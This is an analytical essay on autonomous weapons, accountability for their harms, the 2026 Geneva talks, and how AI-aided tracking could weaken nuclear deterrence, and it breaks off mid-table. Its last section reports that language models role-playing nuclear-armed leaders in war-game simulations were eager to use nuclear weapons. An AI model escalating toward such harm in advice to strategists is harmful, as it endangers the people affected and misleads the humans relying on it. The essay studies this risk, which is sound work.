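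In the most famous case, a UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating forces in Libya the year before and had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari observes that even if the report is right, it doesn't establish that the drones carried out the whole process of choosing targets. He gives a better example, the Israeli Harpy, which flies over an area set in advance, compares the radar signals it detects with a library of hostile ones, and attacks a match without human approval.

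In November 2026, activists said that armed drones able to strike targets independently had reached conflict zones in a few instances but had not been widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners against these weapons have little reason to understate their use, so this is fairly good evidence that independent target selection is still rare. It may also be hard to detect, because the same drone can attack with or without a human selecting the target, and its wreckage may not show which happened.

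### Deciding on a category

The operator who launches a Harpy decides to destroy any hostile radar of certain types within a certain area, but nobody chooses the particular radar it hits. Armies have long used force in similar ways, for example when gunners shell a road junction without knowing who is there. The gunners still choose the exact place and time of the strike, whereas with the Harpy these depend on where and when the weapon detects a matching radar.

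The laws of war require whoever plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The ICRC suggests that the operator must finish this check before launch. Sari thinks this is impossible for a weapon that searches for its target, because the duty concerns the actual object attacked, which nobody has found at that point. He divides the duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding what the law says about that kind of object, and picking out the individual target. People can do much of this in advance, but the machine has to do the last step. Sari's view seems closer to the facts, but its drawback is that an army then meets part of a legal duty through a device that cannot have any duties.

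A weapon in automatic mode can fire without anyone deciding to fire it. Paul Scharre describes one case in *Army of None* (2018). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery detected what looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready. There was no Iraqi missile, and the Patriot killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

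### Who answers for the dead

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked whom we could blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may fight only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
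3. Its programmers are not responsible for behaviour that they could not predict, provided they warned the users of this.
4. The commander is not responsible for an act that he neither ordered nor could foresee.
5. Since nobody is responsible, armies should not use such weapons.

Few people dispute the claim in the title of Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026), and governments accept it too. The experts' draft text stated that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, and Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign against these weapons, welcomed that statement in *Box V* (2026). However, the draft's principle doesn't specify whom a court should charge.

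The usual reply, and a strong one, is that commanders remain answerable for deploying the weapon. A commander who sends the drone in the example above into an area with 200 civilian vehicles can know that it will probably hit one, even if he can't know which. We routinely hold people responsible for foreseeable risks. A man who fires a rifle into a crowd is responsible even if he had no particular victim in mind. Unpredictable behaviour excuses a commander only if he had no reason to expect it, and he has good reason to expect it from an untested weapon.

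The gap remains only when everyone was careful. The engineers tested the weapon thoroughly and the commander chose an empty area, but it still killed a shepherd because of a flaw that no test had revealed. Faulty artillery shells also kill people without anyone being to blame, and few conclude that armies should give up artillery. Sparrow could answer that a shell does not select its victim, but it is hard to see why this would matter to the shepherd's family. In either case, they can ask the state for compensation even if no individual committed a crime.

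A more ordinary problem is that many people each contribute a little to what an autonomous weapon does. One team collects the training images, another sets the threshold, a general approves the weapon and a lieutenant switches it on. Each can reasonably point to the others, as officials did after the strike on the school in Minab. This is a failure of organisation, and an army can reduce it by naming in advance the officer who answers for each activation. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues for leaving autonomous weapons to experienced operators who know the laws of war, and warns that most proposed restrictions would put more lives at risk.

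### Two patrol vessels

When an autonomous weapon damages another state, the question of who is responsible can affect whether the two states go to war. Suppose two countries, Arland and Borland, both claim the waters around a reef, and each patrols them with an armed, uncrewed boat. Arland has programmed its boat to follow intruders closely and to switch on its targeting radar if one comes within a kilometre. Borland has programmed its boat to fire if another vessel approaches with its targeting radar on, since that usually means an attack is about to start. One night the boats meet. Arland's boat follows Borland's and switches on its radar, Borland's fires, Arland's fires back, and within 40 seconds both are sinking. Neither government ordered the exchange or knew about it until it was over.

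Both boats did what their owners had approved, and the fight came from the combination of two sets of rules that no one had tested together. Neither "accident" nor "attack" describes it well, because nothing malfunctioned and nobody chose to attack.

The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from a "mere frontier incident". In *Oil Platforms* (2003), it asked whether Iran had aimed specifically at the United States, although it accepted that mining a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence. These judgments suggest that scale and intention both matter, but lawyers disagree about how much. The United States claims a right to defend itself against any unlawful use of force.

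A state is responsible for what its navy does even when sailors exceed their orders, so the exchange is best described as an unintended use of force for which both states are responsible. If the two governments see it that way, they can hold an inquiry, pay compensation and change the software. If Borland calls it an armed attack, it may feel entitled to strike the port that Arland's boat came from. But both boats have sunk and there is no attack left to stop, so that strike would look more like a reprisal, which international law forbids.

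States have settled worse incidents. In October 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan mistook British fishing boats in the North Sea for Japanese torpedo boats and opened fire, killing two fishermen. Britain came close to war, but an international commission investigated and Russia paid £66,000. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The frigate's Phalanx, an automated anti-missile gun, was on standby. Iraq called the attack a mistake and apologised, and the United States, which was leaning towards Iraq in the Iran-Iraq war, accepted the apology.

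Both settlements depended on a believable story about human error. A government that meant to attack can blame its software, so its rival has reason to doubt that explanation even when it is true. Arland could support its case by handing over the boat's logs, though they would reveal how its other boats fight. It could also withdraw every boat with the same rules. If it left twenty of them at the reef, it would have a much harder time calling the next exchange unintended, because it would already know what they do. An incidents agreement could settle some of this in advance.

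The ICRC (2021) listed "dangers of conflict escalation" among the risks of autonomous weapons, and this is one way escalation could happen. Baldwin's definition of security easily covers this case, since each state lost a boat it had. The idea of an attack fits less well, and deterrence relies on that idea. Borland's threat to retaliate cannot discourage an exchange of fire that nobody in Arland chose, although it might discourage Arland from sending such boats.

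### When only a machine is lost

Whether a government retaliates also depends on whether anyone died. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off, saying they might have killed 150 people and would not have been proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone.

Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this pattern in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He put national security professionals through crisis scenarios in which the enemy had shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and those who had lost a drone responded with more restraint. The drones had remote pilots, but restraint seems just as likely after the loss of an autonomous boat, since no one on the losing side dies in either case. His games don't show how leaders would react if the lost machine had fired first.

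An earlier RAND study, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, is more worrying. It describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which autonomous weapons were widely used. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons, and the researchers concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. This was a single game, played before today's language models existed, so it can show that such escalation is conceivable but provides little evidence of how often it would happen.

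Critics of autonomous weapons worry that they will make leaders more willing to go to war. A government that risks no soldiers loses one of the strongest reasons to stay out of a war. Survey experiments by James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke in 2015 found that Americans were more willing to support force when it involved drone strikes rather than ground troops. Iran's decision to shoot at a drone in 2019 suggests that a rival may also be more willing to attack a drone than a crewed aircraft.

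Both claims can be true, because they concern different quantities:

Wars = confrontations × share of confrontations that escalate

If uncrewed weapons halve the share of confrontations that escalate to war but make confrontations five times as common, there will be two and a half times as many wars. Restraint after the loss of an uncrewed weapon reduces the number of wars only if it cuts the rate of escalation by a larger factor than cheap machines increase confrontations. Nobody has measured both factors, so it is unproven whether uncrewed forces prevent wars or cause them. The restraint also protects only one side. If Borland's uncrewed boat had sunk a crewed ship, the sailors' families would have been as angry as if a crewed boat had done it.

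### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. Before the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting those negotiations. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than half of the convention's members in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

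Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States and Russia had looked set to oppose negotiations from the start. Turkey had already told the expert group in September that its work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument. ABC News reports that Russia and the United States, like other leading developers of AI weapons, want fewer restrictions.

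Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft changed on the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, it said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold, who writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both countries in his title. He says the United States helped to weaken the text earlier in the week, but in his account of the final hours only Russia makes specific objections. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to both countries.

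The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the rules could be legally binding or optional. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

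Countries that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under that convention disappointed them. Most states joined those treaties, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

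## Strategic stability when AI speeds up war and finds hidden weapons

The Geneva talks were about weapons that attack without a human decision. But AI could also make nuclear war more likely by helping one state find the missiles another needs for retaliation, even if people make every decision. In the late 1950s, when the weapons at risk were bombers on open airfields, strategists worked out why this kind of vulnerability is dangerous.

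### What makes a balance stable

Many people at the time thought that nuclear weapons had made a major war almost impossible. The American journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had 10,000 warheads and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Russian attack would still be folly. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, objected that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach Russia. Wohlstetter estimated that even in strong shelters at ten separate bases, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack.

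Wohlstetter counted six hurdles for a country that wants to retaliate. It must run its forces safely and affordably in peacetime, get some of them through the attack, decide to retaliate and pass on the order, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. Losses compound from one hurdle to the next. If five missiles survive, and each has an 80% chance of receiving the order and a 70% chance of getting past the defences, fewer than three arrive on average.

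Strategists still use the distinction between stable and unstable balances that the economist Thomas Schelling drew in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). When two countries can each destroy the other, the balance between them is stable only if each could still do so after being struck first. Schelling compared an unstable balance to a gunfight in a Western. Either man could kill the other with his revolver, but it was not certain that both would die, so whoever shot first had an advantage. If both men were sure to live long enough to shoot back, neither would have much reason to shoot first.

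This reasoning reverses some ordinary moral judgements. A well-hidden missile that can only destroy cities makes the balance more stable because its owner gains nothing by firing it first, while an accurate missile that can destroy other missiles makes it less stable, even though it might kill far fewer people.

### When fear makes an attack rational

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, turned the distinction into a calculation. Daniel Ellsberg, another economist at RAND, asked how likely an enemy attack would have to seem before a government preferred to strike first. If peace costs nothing, and q is the probability that the enemy will attack, the government prefers to strike when

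q × (cost of being struck first) > cost of striking first

The threshold, which Ellsberg called the "critical risk", is therefore

cost of striking first / cost of being struck first

Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of damage if it were struck first, and 90 if it struck first, because the enemy's surviving missiles would still destroy most of its cities. Its government prefers to strike only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 90% likely. Now suppose AI-aided targeting lets it destroy most of those missiles on the ground, so that it would suffer only 30 units of damage if it struck first. The threshold falls to 30%. The government still prefers peace, in which it suffers no damage, but it would now start a war over a much weaker fear of attack.

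The numbers represent a government's preferences, which nobody can measure. The calculation also treats the choice as a single decision, although a government that waits can look for more evidence or contact the other side. It can still help show whether a new weapon strengthens or weakens the incentive to strike first. Ellsberg used it to criticise the idea of placing unprotected medium-range missiles in Europe. They would add to an American first strike, but few would survive a Soviet one. The Soviet Union would therefore have more reason to expect an attack and would need less certainty before striking first. A system that tracks enemy missiles has a similar defect, because it is most useful before those missiles are launched.

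Schelling explained how such fears can feed each other. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether two rational players could be trapped by their expectations of each other. His book introduces the problem with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

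In the example of Arland and Borland, the two countries with the patrol boats, Arland has the new tracking system and a threshold of 30%. Borland has no such system, but being struck has become worse for it, say 120 instead of 100, so its threshold has fallen from 90% to 75%. In a quiet year, each government sees a 1% chance that the other will attack by mistake or in a fit of madness, and both wait. Then a crisis raises the chance of a mistaken attack by Borland to 35%, so Arland prefers to strike. Borland's government can work this out and is almost certain that Arland will attack, so it prefers to strike too. The 35% risk of an attack has become a near certainty, although both governments wanted peace.

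Schelling found the same jump in his simplest model. When the original risk was below a certain level, the players' fear of each other's fear added nothing to it, and above that level both attacked. His players knew each other's risks exactly, which real governments don't. Borland might never learn about Arland's tracking system and so stay calm, or it might believe in a system that doesn't work. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND warned in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that what adversaries believe about AI may matter as much as what it can do.

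### Finding launchers that move

Missile silos can't move, so a country that wants its missiles to survive often puts some on trucks or submarines. Trucks hide by moving around. Horowitz describes how drones could watch the trucks continuously while algorithms combine the images with other intelligence, fast enough to follow them almost in real time. An attacker might then destroy the trucks with conventional weapons.

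A little probability shows how good such a system would have to be. If a country has n launchers and an attacker destroys each with independent probability p, then

Average number of survivors = n × (1 − p)

Chance that none survives = pⁿ

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
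| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 20 | 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 95% to 99% makes an attacker about sixty times as likely to destroy all 100. Even at 99%, there is a 63% chance that at least one launcher survives, which might be enough to destroy a city. Only a government that already expected to be attacked would be likely to accept those odds.

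A country with 20 launchers is in much greater danger. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly safe for now, but thinks smaller forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. It also thinks fear of advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason China is building more nuclear missiles. Schelling had shown why larger forces are harder to destroy. If each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, and the defender needs 100 missiles to survive, an attacker needs just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, but more than 2,400 against a force of 800.

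The probabilities in the table are extremely high for a real war. To destroy a launcher, the attacker must find it, hit wherever it is when the weapon arrives, and do enough damage. For an overall chance of 95%, each step has to succeed more than 98% of the time. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 13 kilometres away after 20 minutes. Horowitz adds that the attacker would have to track every launcher at once, across a possibly very large country, while the defender tries to hide them.

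In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, but a survey commissioned by the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Sensors have improved greatly since. Israel said that it destroyed at least half of Iran's launchers in June 2025, but it had almost two weeks and controlled much of the sky. A nuclear first strike would have to destroy a far larger share of launchers in less than an hour.

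AI can also help a country hide its weapons. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist argues that machines could deceive an enemy's sensors and thicken the fog of war. Suppose the owner of the 100 launchers adds 100 decoys that the attacker can't distinguish from them. An attacker with only 100 weapons can then aim at about half of the real launchers, so about 52 survive even if each weapon works 95% of the time. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) argues that AI's stabilising uses all depend on ideal conditions such as transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust. Software meant to help rivals understand each other does depend on such conditions, but decoys don't, and neither does a program that plans unpredictable routes for a country's own trucks.

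### One mistake that saves every launcher

The table assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. This assumption is doubtful if the attacker tracks them all with the same satellites, database and image recogniser. A new kind of camouflage that hides one launcher from the recogniser will probably hide any other launcher that uses it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the defender has found such a trick, in which case the attacker has only a 60% chance of destroying each launcher, and about 40 survive. Otherwise the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher is about 98.9%. The overall average is still 95%, so five launchers still survive on average. But the chance that none survives is now about 29%, compared with 0.6% when the errors were independent.

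Shared data therefore make both perfect success and disaster more likely. The 29% might encourage a reckless attacker, while a cautious one would worry about the 40 missiles. The attacker also can't find out in advance whether the trick exists, because peacetime tests will not reveal camouflage that the defender is saving for a war. Defenders have a similar problem. If all their launchers receive orders through one network, or a spy steals their patrol plan, a single failure can expose the whole force.

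### Submarines and the hope of failure

Submarines are harder to find than trucks because radio waves and light do not travel far through seawater. An attacker might put sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use uncrewed vessels to follow any submarine that passes. The US Navy has collected data about the oceans to train programs that track submarines better than people do.

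Horowitz doubts that this will make the seas transparent. Small underwater vehicles have little room for batteries, would have to stay quiet for long periods, and struggle to transmit what they find. Following even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors. He accepts that the danger would grow if AI and the other technologies improved faster than most experts expect. To show how uncertain such forecasts are, he cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers on average expected machines to need about 45 years to do mathematical research. AI was doing it within ten years. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in software, but better algorithms don't by themselves increase an underwater vehicle's battery capacity.

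Schelling thought the United States had to look for ways to detect submarines, partly to protect its own, but he wrote that perhaps it should also "hope that the problem is insoluble". If the Soviet Union could count on its submarines, it would have one less reason to strike first. A navy today has the same conflict. Its officers welcome each successful test of a tracking system, but the test could make their country less safe if the rival learns of it.

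### When conventional war moves too fast

Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act before an enemy can respond. Horowitz worries that a government facing such forces might fear losing a conventional war before it had time to think about nuclear weapons, or even to protect its leaders from a strike. It might therefore authorize field commanders in advance to fire nuclear weapons.

Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either conventional or nuclear warheads. SIPRI gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An enemy that disables one of these satellites to win a conventional battle may appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. If software picks targets by their value to the conventional fight, someone has to specify which ones also belong to the nuclear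 force.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, by the political scientist James Johnson (2025), includes a fictional "2030 Flash War" that starts when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel. Software on each side treats the other's precautions as preparations for an attack. Officers can't keep up with the software's recommendations, diplomats have no influence, and within 48 hours there is a limited nuclear exchange.

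The story is useful for planning because it shows how sensible precautions could look hostile, but it is less convincing as a forecast. Two days is long enough for two presidents to speak to each other, so speed alone would not explain the disaster, which also depends on governments continuing to follow their software when they could stop.

Horowitz also sees reason for calm, because nuclear powers already plan for sudden conventional defeats, and a country that loses quickly may still be able to retaliate later. Shared command systems weaken this argument, because a conventional attack on them could also damage the ability to retaliate.

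SIPRI notes that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bases for strategic bombers and against early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine listed drone attacks among the aerospace attacks that might lead Russia to use nuclear weapons, but it did not use them when Ukraine hit several strategic bombers in June 2025. This shows that an attack on part of a nuclear force need not cause nuclear war. It is weaker evidence of what a smaller nuclear power would do, since Russia's submarines and most of its missiles were never in danger.

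### Firing before the missiles land

A country that doubts whether its missiles would survive an attack can fire them as soon as it detects one. SIPRI says Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch on warning within minutes. France does not have such a policy. China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first and have typically stored their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, although China has been working towards launching on early warning.

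Launch on warning makes tracking less useful to an attacker, who may destroy only empty launchers. This can deter an attack, but it also makes false alarms more dangerous. In the earlier example of a warning system, a nuclear war by mistake was nearly as likely as a real attack. In that case, launching on warning would make war less likely only if it prevented nearly nine in ten real attacks. A country whose submarines could retaliate anyway would struggle to prevent that many more.

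This is the clearest way that tracking by one state can endanger both. If Arland's new system persuades Borland to launch on warning, a fault in Borland's radar can now trigger a strike that destroys Arland. Schelling (1960) wanted arms control to make retaliatory forces "less in need of striking quickly". In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball similarly urges nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation. He thinks keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough. A president with ten minutes to decide has little chance to discover that a warning is false.

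SIPRI suggests requiring several people to approve any use of nuclear weapons. In France, Russia and the United States the leader can decide alone, while China may require a collective decision. More approvals would protect against one person's misplaced trust in a machine, but they take time, which would make it difficult to launch on warning.

### Nuclear weapons without crews

Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously. Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018 and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it. The United States considered flying its new B-21 bomber without a crew, but decided against uncrewed nuclear missions. General Robin Rand, who then commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers, said in 2016 that he liked having "the man in the loop".

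Poseidon comes close to a perfect retaliatory weapon by Schelling's test. It could wait at sea for a long time, it is too slow for a surprise attack on missile silos, and it would mainly threaten coastal cities. Horowitz similarly argues that small nuclear powers could keep uncrewed aircraft or submarines away from vulnerable bases for months, and might then feel less need to strike quickly.

The test covers the incentive to attack but not whether the owner can control the weapon. A crew can question a strange order or report a fault, but an uncrewed submarine that loses contact can only follow the instructions it carries, and its government may not know where it is. Horowitz expects most governments to avoid such weapons because they want to keep control, though he admits that Russia is a large exception.

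### Which states will take the risk

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways. A country with submarines that are safe from attack gains little from a machine that can launch missiles a few minutes sooner, but North Korea or Pakistan, with smaller forces that are easier to attack, might find it tempting. Horowitz thinks this could help explain why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks while Russia has explored uncrewed nuclear weapons.

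The type of government may also matter. A dictator who fears a coup can use machines to reduce the number of officers whose loyalty he needs. He might also dislike giving up control to software, but Horowitz expects his distrust of people to outweigh that in the end.

Trust in the technology also changes over time. Horowitz describes an early period of excitement, when people rely on a system too much, followed by a "trust gap", when they rely on it too little. Union generals showed such a gap during the American Civil War when they preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better ones that were available. Eventually experience brings expectations closer to reality. Horowitz considers the early period the most dangerous for strategic stability. A small trust gap might even help, since an officer who slightly underrates a good warning system will keep checking it.

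The thesis is plausible, but American policy fits it poorly. The United States has had missile submarines since 1960 and still keeps the option of launching on warning. Confidence in its ability to retaliate evidently did not remove the appeal of launching quickly. This may be partly because governments want more from nuclear weapons than safety from attack. According to the *Introduction* to a 2026 collection of essays in the Texas National Security Review, the historian Francis Gavin argues that the United States never fully accepted being deterred and planned for nuclear wars it might win.

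A state's confidence in its forces also depends on what its rivals do. If the United States uses AI to track Chinese or North Korean missiles, it may push those countries towards the dangerous uses of AI that the United States avoids. Horowitz recommends agreements to keep people in control of nuclear launches, but recognises that the states least sure of their forces may be the least willing to sign.

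Nobody can yet test the thesis properly. Horowitz writes that there is "only nascent evidence, at best" about how armed forces will use recent AI in nuclear systems, and that this makes even a weak empirical claim difficult. Most arguments on both sides rest on theory, war games and experience with older machines. That no AI-related nuclear accident has happened so far proves little, because governments have introduced few such systems and would probably keep a near miss secret.

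### A forecast of the enemy's reply

Some supporters of AI in nuclear planning want to give it a much smaller role. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, rejects any machine authority over launches. He wants AI to predict how an adversary would react. He imagines American forces considering a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base on Hainan. The model might estimate a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this estimate as one input among several.

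Planners already have to guess at such reactions, and they might use a model to find one they had overlooked. Peters argues that if AI can predict these reactions better than people can, refusing to use it would be irresponsible. But whether it can is hard to test, because no nuclear power has ever fired a nuclear weapon at another. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can check whether it rains on a tenth of the days when they forecast a 10% chance of rain. SIPRI's distinction between predicting physical events and reading intentions applies here. A model tested on smaller crises might still have some value, but a figure such as 10% would look far more precise than the evidence justifies.

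If a commander would accept a 12% risk of nuclear retaliation but not 25%, a modest error in the model could determine whether the strike goes ahead. Planners could guard against this by checking how the risk estimate changes with different assumptions about China's leaders, and by reporting a range.

### A concept with harder conditions

In their essay in the Texas National Security Review, the editors doubt that strategic stability, as strategists first conceived it, is still possible. They argue that conventional weapons may soon be able to do what once required nuclear ones, that more countries now have the relevant technology, and that psychology has undermined the assumption that leaders are rational.

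Conventional weapons that can destroy missiles change who can make a first strike, but not what makes one tempting, since Ellsberg's threshold depends on losses rather than the kind of warhead. Stability still depends on whether enough weapons would survive an attack, but the spread of technology makes it harder to achieve. A country with two strong rivals needs forces that could survive an attack by both together, and a force large enough for that may frighten each of them.

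The argument about rationality seems stronger, because a theory of incentives predicts little about people who ignore them. But Schelling's model already included a chance that a player would attack through madness or by mistake. AI could raise that chance by misleading a frightened leader or lower it by catching a false alarm. Either effect would change that probability in his model but not the definition of stability.

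Zatsepina uses a broader definition from the nuclear scholar James Acton, under which stability also requires that states have no incentive to build more nuclear weapons. By that standard, AI might weaken stability even if nobody became more likely to strike first, because a country could build hundreds of extra missiles to protect itself from tracking. This disagreement is between two older definitions, neither of which depends on AI.

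AI makes one limit of strategic stability more important. Stability is about whether governments want to strike first, so it does not cover a war that no government chooses to start. If Arland and Borland both had submarines that were perfectly safe from attack, neither would gain from a surprise attack and their balance would be stable, but their patrol boats could still sink each other at the reef.

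## Deterrence when machines reason about strategy

Deterrence needs someone on the other side who notices the threat, believes it and decides not to attack, so it cannot prevent a war that no one decides to start. In *I, Warbot*, Payne asked how anyone could deter a machine. Five years later he had language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states and recorded how they responded to each other's threats. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that such models already advise human strategists.

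### What makes a threat believable

A country's threat to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons is fairly easy to believe, but a threat to use them over a reef or an ally's border is much harder to believe, since doing so could lead to the country's own destruction. Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris.

Schelling thought a government could get around this problem by convincing its rival that war might happen even if the government wouldn't choose it. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell his example of two mountaineers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one of them can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in to get him to move back.

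For the country under threat, giving in makes sense if

(chance of war if it resists − chance of war if it gives in) × cost of war > value of what it gives up

Suppose that Borland values its disputed reef at 10 units and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. To make giving in the better choice for Borland, Arland only has to make war a little more than one percentage point likelier if Borland resists than if it gives in. The chance of war if Borland gives in is easy to overlook, but if war is just as likely either way, Borland may as well keep the reef. But Arland runs the same risk of war, so the winner may be whichever government cares more about the reef or hides its fear better.

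Nobody can look these probabilities up. Arland has to guess how much Borland wants the reef, what it fears and what it believes about Arland. Signals help with this only if a bluffing government would be less likely to send them. Suppose Arland sees a 30% chance that Borland would really fight. An announcement that it will fight changes little, because a bluffer would announce the same thing. But if Borland calls up its reserves, which is expensive, Arland learns something. If a government that is ready to fight would do this 90% of the time and a bluffer 30% of the time, Arland should now put the chance that Borland would fight at

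(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 56%

Arland's figures of 90% and 30% come from what it knows about how governments behave, and so far people have run all of them.

The strongest signal is a commitment, by which Schelling meant giving up the freedom to back down. His best-known illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, which forces the other driver to swerve, but only if the other driver sees it happen.

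### The Soviet Perimeter system

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair (1993), an American expert on nuclear command, revealed that it was an exercise of Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a secret system for retaliating after the Soviet leadership was dead.

Once activated, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communication links with the leadership, and if those were down, it treated the leaders as dead. Accounts differ on what would have happened next. Blair wrote that thousands of warheads would launch automatically, but Schwartz and Horowitz describe a system that passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. West Hawaii Today (2012) supports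 the second account, reporting that a handful of duty officers in Perimeter's bunkers would have decided whether to retaliate. The article is about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems and visited the bunkers in the early 1980s.

If that is right, Perimeter automated only part of the commitment. An officer in the bunker could still refuse, as Petrov refused to pass on his satellite's warning. That officer would have had better evidence than Petrov, because shaking ground is a more reliable sign of a nuclear attack than the flashes of light that Petrov's satellite detected, which turned out to be sunlight. But he would have had no superior to consult.

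Perimeter had a more basic flaw as a threat, because Moscow did not tell its enemies about it. Yarynich later called the secrecy utter stupidity, since such a system deters only an adversary who knows about it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union makes the same mistake.

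A secret Perimeter could still have made both sides safer. Soviet leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch on warning, because they could wait for proof of an attack and expect someone to retaliate even if they were killed. Only the Soviet leaders had to believe in the system for this to work. Perimeter was probably more useful for reassuring them than for deterring an attack.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

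A government might also automate its weapons openly to frighten a rival into backing down. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether this could work. They reasoned that a person may refuse to carry out a suicidal threat, while a computer takes the consequences into account only if someone programs it to.

Their scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, humans control the weapons. In the other, Russia's AI will launch them automatically if it detects a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

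The researchers ran the experiment three times.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would strike if NATO intervened | Willingness to back down |
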